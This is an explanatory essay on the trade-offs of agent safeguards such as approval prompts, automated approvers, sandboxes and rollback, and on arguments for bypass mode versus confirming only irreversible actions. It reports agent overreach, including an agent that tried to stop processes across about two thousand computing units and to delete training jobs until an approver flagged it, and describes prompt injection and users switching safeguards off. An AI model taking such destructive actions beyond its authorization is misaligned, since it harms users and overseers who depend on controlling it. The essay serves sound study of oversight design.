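# The usefulness cost of reversibility safeguards on AI agents, and the pressure to switch them off

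## Reversible actions, safeguards and the kinds of cost they impose

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model combined with ordinary software that can call and execute external tools. With these tools, an agent can run commands, edit files, query databases or send messages. Because it works on real files and accounts, its mistakes do damage that a wrong answer in a chat window does not. Sometimes the cause is overreach (some papers call it overeager behaviour), in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorized while pursuing a harmless task. For example, an agent told to tidy a folder might delete a colleague's drafts. Sometimes the cause is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in a web page or file it reads.

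Developers give agents safeguards, which are any measures that stop a harmful action, delay it or make it possible to undo. But a person who must approve each command loses time, and an agent confined to a sealed environment cannot do some jobs at all. Many users switch safeguards off for such reasons, and people disagree about whether they are wrong to do so.

### How one step runs

An agent works in a loop. Say a programmer asks one to fix a failing test. The model proposes an action as a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as the command that runs the tests. Software around the model checks the call and allows or blocks it. If the call is allowed, the tool runs and its output (here, a list of failed tests) returns to the model, which proposes the next action. A long task can take hundreds of these steps.

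The check can have several layers. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, documents their order for developers who build on its software. Early in the sequence, the software compares the call with a list of forbidden actions and blocks any match, regardless of the user's other settings. It then applies the session's permission mode, a general setting for how much the agent may do without approval. If the mode doesn't settle whether to allow the call, the software checks a list of pre-approved actions. If that doesn't settle it either, the call goes to a function that the developer supplies, which can refer the decision to a person. These checks run outside the model that proposed the action, so a forbidden command stays blocked even when the model has misunderstood the task.

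### What it takes to undo an action

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects in time and at an acceptable cost, and irreversible if nobody can. Reversibility is a matter of degree because "in time" and "acceptable" are, and whether an action counts as reversible often depends on who has to undo it.

An edit to a file under version control is among the easier agent actions to reverse. Version control software, of which Git is the most common, keeps successive versions of a project, so a programmer who dislikes an agent's edit can restore the earlier text in seconds without help. This works only if someone saved the earlier text, and even then it can go wrong. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested the standard undo for a Git commit (a saved version). In ordinary cases it restored everything they measured. When a merge of two lines of work was pending, it restored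 the files but lost Git's record of the merge. When a colleague had committed something after the agent, one common form of the undo command removed the colleague's commit instead of the agent's.

Deleting a database is harder to reverse, even with a backup. Anything customers entered after the backup was made may be lost. Restoring it can take hours, and often only an administrator can do it. Undoing an action can also destroy later work. In a small test database, Waghmare and Sufi undid an agent's creation of a table by dropping the table. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, but a row that someone else had since added to the table was lost.

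Sending an email is at the irreversible end of the range. The sender can delete the stored copy or write again to apologize, but the recipient has still read the message.

Waghmare and Sufi say exact restoration requires that a full record of the prior state exists, that a user or agent already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The email fails the third requirement, and the database fails the second if only an administrator can restore it. They use these requirements to define five classes and suggest a policy for each. The examples below are labels from their draft registry of tools.

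| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | Viewing the changes that Git has staged for the next commit |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved prior state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Making a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
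| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Clearing Git's staged changes |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists: disclosure, or destruction for good | Never act without explicit authorization | Running a write command on a database |

The database command lands in R4 because the tool makes its change permanent before it returns, so the database's own cancel command can't undo it. If the agent saves the old values first, a reverse update can restore them, as it did in the tests. So the same command can be reversible or irreversible depending on what happened just before it. Whether closing a browser tab can be undone also depends on the circumstances. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain form field in the Chromium and Firefox builds tested, but in Safari only if the page had saved the text itself. An unsaved draft in a richer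 editor came back empty in all three browsers.

The five classes are a useful vocabulary, but sorting real tools into them takes judgment about the setting. The registry covers 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It puts 333 of them in R0, 115 in R4 and relatively few in between. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools with AI assistance, his 148 ratings matched the registry in only 75 cases and were stricter in 67. The differences involved such questions as whether an outsider might see the change and who can perform the recovery. Both authors acknowledge that the review was not an independent check.

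### Five kinds of safeguard

The oldest and simplest safeguard is the approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses one proposed action before it runs. It works at the check stage of the loop and relies on the person to notice anything wrong with the action.

An automated approver allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a person. Some approvers apply fixed rules, so a given call always gets the same answer. Others use a second language model, which can weigh context that fixed rules don't cover but can also make mistakes nobody anticipated.

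A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent's actions can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, explains that permission settings determine whether the agent asks before an action, while a sandbox determines what the action can touch once it runs. A sandbox can replace some permission prompts. With one of Claude Code's sandbox settings, commands that stay inside the sandbox run without a prompt, on the reasoning that they can do little damage there.

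Rollback means restoring a saved earlier state after an unwanted action, and usually a person orders it. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) describes an agent that can order a rollback itself. In one run the agent was solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. After placing one box, the agent spent six turns moving around without pushing the other. It asked to return to the checkpoint from before those six turns, which kept the first box in place, and then solved the puzzle by a different route. A checkpoint captures the whole state of a puzzle but not everything an agent affects outside one, so restoring an agent's files will not recall a message it has sent.

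The last safeguard is training: developers can train an agent to stop and ask when it is unsure or about to do something it cannot undo. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an early version, in which a learning agent uses a classifier to estimate whether it has entered a state it cannot leave, and decides from that estimate when to call for a person. This safeguard needs no external system, but it depends on the agent recognizing when to stop, whereas a sandbox works whether or not the agent notices a problem.

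### One product's settings, from asking to bypass

Claude Code, which runs in a programmer's terminal or editor, is an example of a product that combines these parts. It has six permission modes, which Anthropic describes as different tradeoffs between convenience and oversight. The table lists them roughly from most to least restrictive.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
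|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folders, and a few other harmless actions | A person decides |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that an automated approver allows where one is available | Edits wait until a person approves a written plan |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands in the working folders | A person decides |
| Don't ask | Reading files in the working folders, and tools that the user approved in advance | The software refuses it |
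| Auto | Whatever an automated approver lets through | The approver blocks it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few exceptions still prompt |

The order is only rough because "Don't ask" does not fit on a single scale. It strictly limits what may run but never interrupts anyone, which suits a script that works overnight with nobody there to answer.

The modes do not follow reversibility closely either. "Accept edits" lets the agent use the ordinary delete command inside the working folder, and a deleted file is lost if nobody had saved a copy elsewhere. The mode allows actions based on their location and the type of command, which software can determine much more easily than whether a copy exists.

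Auto mode, now the default for most interactive sessions, replaces most approval prompts with an automated approver. Bypass mode generally means that the agent acts with no approval prompts and no automated approver. Claude Code's version still blocks actions that the user's rules forbid, and it asks before deleting anything critical, such as the user's whole home folder, unless the user has turned that prompt off too. Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments and warns that it offers no protection against prompt injection. The first time someone starts an interactive session in this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility, and the software saves the answer so that it doesn't ask again.

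Whether moving down the table makes the work less safe depends on what takes the prompt's place. Replacement means exchanging a safeguard for a less burdensome one that protects at least as well. Erosion means removing or weakening a safeguard without putting anything equally protective in its place. A programmer who turns on bypass mode on a laptop full of personal files has eroded a safeguard. A programmer who turns on the same setting in a sealed container with no internet access and nothing valuable inside may have replaced one.

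### What a safeguard costs

The usefulness cost of a safeguard is the work, time, attention or money lost because of it. The most obvious loss is time spent waiting. An agent that has asked a question does nothing until someone answers, and if that person is at lunch, a ten-minute job takes an hour. An automated approver answers much sooner but still adds a call to a second model before the action can run.

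Approval prompts take up attention as well as time. A prompt that takes two seconds to answer may still break a person's concentration on something else. People also become less attentive as they answer more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. Michael and Roesner cite research on permission systems in which users who felt overwhelmed by prompts granted more than they should have. Approval fatigue therefore weakens the protection that prompts provide. The two researchers tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the products tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automatic review with little for the user to see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to grant it in advance.

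Safeguards also make errors. A false block is a harmless action that a safeguard stops, and a missed harm is a harmful action that it lets through. For an approver of a given quality, being stricter means more false blocks and fewer missed harms. For example, Claude Code's approver blocks a forced deletion if the target is a placeholder whose value it cannot see. The deletion may be harmless, in which case the agent has to try again with the path written out. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return, so false blocks can also delay the work and take up the user's attention.

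Safeguards make some tasks impossible. An agent in a sandbox without internet access cannot download a missing library or look at a live web page. In "Don't ask" mode, a command fails if nobody approved it in advance, even when the task requires it. Other tasks, such as sending an invoice, are irreversible by nature. For those, the options are to trust the agent, ask a person or leave the task undone.

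Computing is the easiest cost to measure in money. Each check by Claude Code's approver sends the proposed action and part of the session's history to a second model. On Enterprise plans and accounts billed through the API, Anthropic counts those calls towards the customer's usage. File reads and most edits in the working folder skip the check, so the overhead comes mainly from shell commands and network access. Rollback also has a running cost, because saved copies take up storage.

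### The trade-off as a formula

Reinforcement learning researchers described this trade-off well before anyone sold coding agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and it ignores anything the reward leaves out. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward counts only speed, the agent breaks the vase. In the second example, an agent must break eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is unwanted. A rule against all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

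Their alternative was to put a price on lost options. At each step the agent receives

R − βD

where R is the reward for the task, D measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β (beta) is a positive number, chosen by the designer, that sets how much reward one unit of D cancels. The baseline is a state for comparison, such as the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. With a sensible β, the penalty for the broken vase outweighs the few seconds saved, while the value of the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs.

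Relative reachability is one way of measuring D. Take every state x that the world could be in, N of them in all, and write reach(s, x) for how reachable x is from a state s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. Then

D = (1/N) × the sum over all x of max(reach(baseline, x) − reach(current, x), 0).

D is the average loss of reachable states compared with the baseline. If an idle agent could reach ten states and breaking the vase makes four of them unreachable, D is 0.4. Breaking more things makes more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

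Under the formula, if every useful course of action has some D above zero, a large enough β makes inaction the best policy. If R and D are totals over a whole task and inaction is the baseline, an agent that does nothing has D = 0 and keeps whatever reward idleness brings, R₀. A course of action with reward R and deviation D beats idleness only if R − βD > R₀, or equivalently β < (R − R₀)/D. Suppose the omelette is worth 10, idleness is worth 0 and the broken eggs come to D = 0.2. At β = 10, cooking scores 8, so the agent cooks. At β = 50, cooking and idleness both score 0. At β = 100, cooking scores −10, so the agent does nothing.

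An agent that can walk round the vase without increasing D will do so at any β. The version of relative reachability that ignores how long a change takes to undo gives reversible changes no penalty, so even an enormous β does not deter the agent from a task made up entirely of reversible steps. The version that counts the time penalizes reversible changes slightly too, so a large enough β discourages nearly everything.

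The choice of baseline can also cause harm. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline instead of inaction, the relative-reachability agent in a toy sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. Their results come from small grid worlds, and they tuned β separately for each one to score best on a measure of what the designer really wanted, which nobody deploying an agent in an office would have.

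Computing reachability between all pairs of states is also impractical in a large world. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) used a method that takes less computation. They trained a model to put pairs of events from an agent's experience in chronological order. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one, something irreversible probably happened in between. They define an action's degree of reversibility as the probability that the agent gets back to the state it started from, assuming it then behaves in the way most likely to return it there. An agent can use the estimate to subtract a penalty from the reward, as in the formula, or to reject any action that falls below a threshold.

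Rejecting actions by a threshold is close to what an automated approver does today, and it has the same problem. A threshold set too high also blocks irreversible steps that the task needs, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the single threshold as too coarse and as needing to be reset for each new environment, and adds an explicit rollback step to the learning process.

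## The case for letting agents act without asking

A penalty set too high stops an agent from doing anything, and so does an approval prompt when nobody is there to answer it. Supporters of letting agents act without asking start from this problem. They add that most of what agents do is harmless or easy to undo, and that people approve most prompts out of habit. They conclude that people supervise better by watching the work, stepping in when it goes wrong and reviewing the result than by approving each step.

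### Unattended and parallel work

By default, Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

Approval prompts also limit how many agents one person can run. If each agent asks for approval every five minutes, and each request takes thirty seconds to judge properly, one agent takes up a tenth of the person's time. Ten agents take up all of it, leaving no time to review their results.

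Requiring approval reduces agents' usefulness most on problems they solve by trial and error. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, describes coding agents as brute-force tools. An agent with a clear goal and a way to test progress can keep trying solutions until one works. For example, it can try one index after another on a slow database query and time each result. Willison writes that having agents ask a person before each attempt "dramatically reduces their effectiveness".

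A few weeks later Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, said bypass mode felt like a completely different product. He had used it to finish three projects in two days. In one, Claude Code got a text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware in 40 minutes, with three further instructions, while he had breakfast and worked on other things. He called all three projects "side quests", done out of curiosity. If he is typical, the benefit includes work people would otherwise never have started, which comparing completion times would miss. But this is one enthusiast's account, and he did not repeat the projects with approvals switched on.

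Companies use agents this way too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight that try to raise evaluation scores and leave finished code changes for people to review in the morning. Nuro runs them in auto mode, so an automated approver still checks their actions. The need for unattended work is a reason not to make agents wait for a person, but it doesn't by itself favour bypass mode over an automated approver.

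### When a prompt is worth its cost

An approval prompt is worth its cost if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the proposed action is harmful, d is the probability that the person notices and refuses a harmful action, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose one action in 20,000 would do $10,000 of damage, so the expected loss per action is 50 cents. Ten seconds of a developer's time at $72 an hour costs 20 cents. An attentive person who catches every harmful action saves 50 cents for 20, and the prompt is worthwhile. A person who catches one in ten saves 5 cents, and it isn't.

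Supporters of fewer prompts think that an agent's actions are usually unlikely to cause harm, and that the harm is smaller than people assume. In support of the first point, Claude classified only 0.8% of a sample of tool calls from Anthropic's public API as irreversible. On the second, a bad edit to a file under version control usually does little damage.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another had stopped caring because the requests were so similar. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding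 agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Both studies rely on self-reports, but their findings are consistent with an Anthropic experiment in which paid testers refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

### Watching, interrupting and reviewing

Approving each step is only one way to supervise an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four kinds of oversight work among developers: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, which let respondents report more than one habit, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 30.8% review changes step by step.

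Watching an agent work can reveal problems that individual permission prompts would not, because each command in a misguided plan may look fine on its own. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). People do seem to use their judgment when a question is large enough to need it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

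Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied use of Claude Code and the company's public API. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%, even though they also approved actions automatically more often. Anthropic concluded that experienced users were still supervising the agent, but in a different way. The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic therefore advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action, because it expects such a rule to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

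A person who watches an agent instead of approving each action may step in too late to prevent harm. They can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a deletion can finish before anyone has read the command. Only 34% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for intervening. The main reasons for interrupting in Anthropic's data were also about steering: 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So the evidence mostly shows that people interrupt to keep the work on course. Whether they also prevent harm depends on how much of the damage they can undo afterwards.

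Supervising an agent is also tiring. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people supervising an agent as it used websites were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But supervision added to their mental load and narrowed their attention, so they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs.

### How long agents run, and how often people step in

The February 2026 study is the main quantitative support for the claim that agents could safely have more freedom. Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn, which is longer than all but one in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

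Anthropic inferred that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If new capabilities alone had lengthened the agent's turns, turn length should have jumped with each new model release. It rose smoothly, which suggests that users were learning to trust the agent, giving it more ambitious tasks or benefiting from improvements to the product.

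The second piece of evidence is Anthropic staff's own use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the tool's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

For comparison, Anthropic cited the research organisation METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of finishing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warned against comparing this directly with its own figure, because METR's is the time a person would need for tasks in a test with no real consequences, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran.

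The study's other caveats matter more for the inference:

- Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and harder tasks make turns longer.
- The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggested that a doubling of the user base and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work might explain it.
- Claude itself judged how hard each internal task was and whether it had succeeded.
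- Nearly all the Claude Code sessions involved software, where people can test and compare results more easily than in law or medicine.

The smooth rise is weak evidence of unused capability. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would blur any jump at a model's release, as would users switching to the new model over several weeks. The newsletter Latent Space noted that the longest turns grew longer again when Opus 4.6 came out, which suggests that new models may affect turn length. Longer turns show that users let the agent keep working, but they don't show whether the work was good.

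The staff figures include a success rate, so they are more direct evidence of what agents can handle. But the success rate covers only the hardest category of task, while Anthropic describes the intervention figure as an average per session. New models also came out during those months, and a better model would succeed more often and need less help even if reducing supervision had no effect. The figures are good evidence that people could step in less as the agent improved, but much weaker evidence that it would have done equally well with less supervision at the start.

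### Bypass mode in a disposable container

Some developers who accept that agents make dangerous mistakes still use bypass mode, because they run the agent where a mistake can do little damage. They put it in a container, a sandbox with its own files and programs that they can delete and rebuild. Willison told his audience both to always use bypass mode and to never use it, then resolved the contradiction by telling them to use it in a sandbox.

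Willison's *Designing agentic loops* lists three risks: commands that destroy something the user values, theft of code or secrets, and use of the machine to attack someone else. Running the agent in a container holding only a copy of the project largely removes the first. The other two depend on the network, so the user must also restrict which sites the agent can contact, which Willison considers much harder than restricting files. He prefers a rented cloud machine, because any damage would mostly affect someone else's computer.

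*Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, by the economist who writes as paulgp, also argues that whether bypass mode is acceptable depends entirely on the environment, however much the user trusts the model. An agent started in an unprotected home folder can reach the user's login keys and every other project stored there. A container lowers L in the formula, and when L is low enough, the prompt wastes even an attentive reader's time. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in *How we contain Claude across products*, which says the company publishes a ready-made container configuration so that the agent can run without approvals.

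Willison has kept to this view as automated approvers have improved. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), he agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and said he would put more effort into running agents that cannot reach harmful data or tools at all. His reason, given in his blog posts on sandboxing, is that he distrusts lists of supposedly safe commands and would rather assume that an agent can do anything its process is allowed to do.

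This argument does not justify the way many people use bypass mode. Willison himself thought in 2025 that most people ran it without a sandbox and hoped to catch any mistakes in time.

### Rare losses, misplaced trust and live accounts

An average can look reassuring even when a few actions account for nearly all the expected damage. If the loss in the earlier example were $1 million instead of $10,000, the expected loss per action would be $50, and a person who caught only one harmful action in ten would save an average of $5 per action for 20 cents of attention. Anthropic acknowledges that its averages can hide the riskiest deployments. It also describes an internal case in which Claude, during a long session, tried to stop processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode's approver flagged the commands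 before they ran.

Supporters can reply that a tired person might well have approved those commands, so the case is stronger evidence against bypass mode than for prompts. Their better reply is that the possible loss can be limited. Anthropic argues that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage one failure could do keeps growing as agents get more access. It therefore puts most of its engineering effort into restricting what agents can reach. But it makes a real concession where L is largest, by still telling users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers depend on).

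People may also be intervening less because they trust agents more, whether or not the agents deserve it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and the survey found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee described crossing their fingers and hoping. These are correlations among volunteers, so they can't establish that autonomy makes people careless, but they do show that people who switch off prompts don't necessarily monitor the agent actively instead.

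Anthropic answers that experienced users interrupt more, and that its staff got better results while intervening less. More interruptions may indicate good supervision while fewer interventions indicate a better agent, since the first figure is a rate per turn across users and the second is a count per session over time. But if both changes are treated as good signs, neither figure can show that supervision is getting worse. Detecting that would require counting the harmful actions that watchers missed. Anthropic has since acknowledged that watching and interrupting is fallible too, especially when one person runs many agents.

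The container argument has a different gap, because deleting a container does not restore a customer database that the agent changed from inside the container using a valid password. Willison's reply is to give the agent no credentials where possible, and otherwise only credentials for a test system or with a tight spending limit. When he wanted Claude Code to deploy test applications to the hosting company Fly.io, he created a separate organisation with a $5 budget and a key that worked nowhere else. Sachin Malhotra, an Anthropic employee, extends the idea to live systems in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026). He would replace yes-or-no permissions with allowances that refill over time and depend on how reversible an action is, and keep people in charge of emergency powers whose misuse might go unnoticed.

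A newer technique keeps the password out of the container. In the sandboxes that Willison helped to release in November 2026, software outside the sandbox can add the real credential to requests bound for approved sites. This prevents the agent from leaking the password, but the agent can still ask an approved site to delete something, so the account also needs limited permissions. Willison's examples were mostly experiments with open-source code, which needed little access to anything valuable. By contrast, an agent that pays suppliers needs an account that can pay them. A spending limit caps the possible loss but cannot recover a payment sent to the wrong company.

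## The case for keeping actions reversible and confirming only what cannot be undone

An agent that pays suppliers will make some payments that nobody can reverse. People who favour reversibility would have the agent ask for approval before steps like these and act alone almost everywhere else. They argue that a mistake does little harm if someone can undo it quickly, so only the few irreversible steps justify interrupting a person.

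Several designs for agent software follow this plan. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes one in which the software running the agent classifies every call as reversible or irreversible. It holds the changes from a reversible call in memory, then makes them permanent or discards them, while irreversible calls go through a separate procedure. In *Parallax* (2026), the software saves a copy of the affected file, setting or database record before each destructive action, and irreversible actions on outside systems should require a person's approval. Other systems run a command first and roll it back if it proves harmful. Developers often say they want agents whose actions they can undo.

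In the constitution it wrote to guide Claude's behaviour, Anthropic says Claude should not check in more than a simple task requires, and should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid such harm even when someone has asked for the action, which is in one respect stricter than the policy of asking first.

### How rare irreversible actions are

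The policy seems to sacrifice little usefulness because irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, or about 8,000 in a random sample of 998,481 from its public API. Claude judged whether each action appeared irreversible, using context such as the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible.

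Anthropic compared Claude's classifications with internal data where it could, but its staff could not inspect the sampled calls because of privacy constraints. Claude could also see little of what happened outside the conversation, such as whether a financial trade had really gone through or whether the call came from a test. A deletion is hard to classify if nothing in the conversation indicates whether a backup exists.

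If the estimate is right, an agent that makes 200 calls in a long task takes 1.6 irreversible actions on average. Confirming only those would mean one or two prompts instead of 200. But the number varies widely between jobs. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and a coding agent may edit the same file many times, with each edit counting as a separate call. When an agent answers customers' emails, every reply is irreversible, so the policy would require approval for each one.

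The estimate also reflects the current restrictions on agents. Up to 80% of the calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. Agents with fewer restrictions might take irreversible actions more often.

The number of irreversible calls also doesn't measure how much harm they could do. Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (potentially substantial harm). Sending meeting reminders, which can't be undone, averaged 1.7, while deploying patches to live web applications, which developers can often reverse, averaged 3.6. If one of the 8,000 irreversible calls destroyed a company's only customer database, it could do more damage than all the others combined.

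### When a prompt or a snapshot pays for itself

Whether to ask depends on the expected loss as well as on reversibility. The rule for when a prompt is worth its cost, p × d × L > c, comes from comparing two expected costs. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is pL, the probability of harm times its size. If the agent asks, the user pays c every time, and a harmful action still goes ahead whenever the reviewer fails to catch it, which happens with probability 1 − d. The total is then c + p(1 − d)L. Asking is cheaper when

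c + p(1 − d)L < pL,

which simplifies to pdL > c.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that judging a prompt takes 30 seconds of a person's time, which costs $0.83 at $100 an hour. Let d be 0.136, the share of planted dangerous commands that paid testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. The other values are only illustrative.

| Loss if the harmful action goes ahead | Value of a prompt when the reviewer catches 13.6% | Value when the reviewer catches everything |
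|---|---|---|
| $50 | less than $0.01 | $0.05 |
| $5,000 | $0.68 | $5 |
| $500,000 | $68 | $500 |

With the inattentive reviewer, an 83-cent prompt breaks even when it guards against a loss of about $6,100, so it isn't worth using for a $5,000 loss. For a $500,000 loss, it's worth about 80 times its cost. With a perfect reviewer, the break-even loss is $833.

Nobody knows precisely how likely an action is to be harmful (p), so decisions close to the break-even point are unreliable. The decision to ask before risking a $500,000 loss is much more reliable, because asking would still be worthwhile if only one action in 80,000 were harmful.

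Irreversible actions tend to have a larger L because nobody can recover any of the loss afterwards. But the rule depends on the loss that remains after the best available recovery, so an irreversible reminder email doesn't need a prompt, while a reversible change that could close an online shop for two hours might. "Confirm only what cannot be undone" approximates this rule, and it works best where the irreversible actions are also the ones that cause the largest losses.

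Supporters can also hope that people will read prompts more carefully when they are rare. If d rose from 0.136 to 0.5, the prompt guarding against a $5,000 loss would be worth $2.50, well above its cost. Research on approval fatigue makes some improvement plausible, but its size is unknown.

The cost c should include reading time, any time the agent sits idle while it waits, and the chance that the reviewer refuses something harmless. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader model in which an agent chooses among staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. The model subtracts the burden of interrupting and questioning people from the benefits of the action. Separately, it requires the agent to act only within what the user has verifiably authorized, however confident the agent is that the user would agree. Without that requirement, an agent could spend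 someone's money without consent whenever the expected benefit looked large enough.

A similar rule applies to snapshots, which are saved copies that make a rollback possible. A snapshot is worth taking if

p × A > s,

where A is the loss it would avoid and s is the cost of making and keeping it. Suppose a snapshot would reduce a $5,000 loss to $50, the price of the time needed to restore the files. With the same p, it is worth taking at any cost up to $4.95. Copying a small folder costs far less than that, while copying a huge database before every command might cost more.

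The snapshot rule omits the reviewer's attentiveness, d, because nobody has to spot the harmful action in advance. Someone does have to notice the damage before the snapshot expires, and if that happens only half the time, the snapshot is worth half as much. But damage is often easier to notice than a dangerous command. A missing folder is obvious to the person who needs it, even if the command that deleted it looked routine.

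With the snapshot, a confirmation prompt is also no longer worthwhile. The possible loss falls to $50, so asking first is worth less than a cent, even though the action is just as likely to go wrong. This is the economic argument for making actions reversible before giving an agent more freedom.

### How often to check work that the agent can redo

Reversible work still needs checking, because an early mistake can spoil everything the agent builds on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when an agent should stop and ask a person to confirm its progress. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. When the result looked wrong, people usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and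 waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model that minimizes the time needed to finish a task correctly. Let aₘ be the probability that the agent performs step m correctly. After one error, the model treats every later step as wrong too. If the user last confirmed step i and next checks step j, the probability of finding everything correct is

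aᵢ₊₁ × aᵢ₊₂ × … × aⱼ.

The expected time always includes the user's check. If everything is correct, the remaining time is what the best schedule needs from step j onward. If something is wrong, the user also has to inspect the steps after i until they find the first error and correct it, and the agent has to redo the work from there. The model adds up these times for every possible location of the first error, weighting each by its probability.

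An algorithm finds the best schedule for checks by working backwards from the final step, which the user always checks. In one five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and the later steps 85% or 90% of the time. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the fastest schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5. Checking less often would risk more repeated work, and also checking step 4 would take more time than it saved.

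To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred them.

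The time saved depended heavily on when the agent went wrong. Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People spent more time on confirmations overall, but each one took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

Scheduled checks would probably help less with more accurate agents. The researchers set the agent's accuracy at between 87.5% and 93% per step, so it would finish only about a third of tasks without an error. They based this on real agents and on benchmarks from the time of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which far more capable models have since replaced. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and a check on an error-free task only takes time. The participants also compared scheduled checks only with a check at the end, so the experiment does not show how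 much time people would save compared with approving every step.

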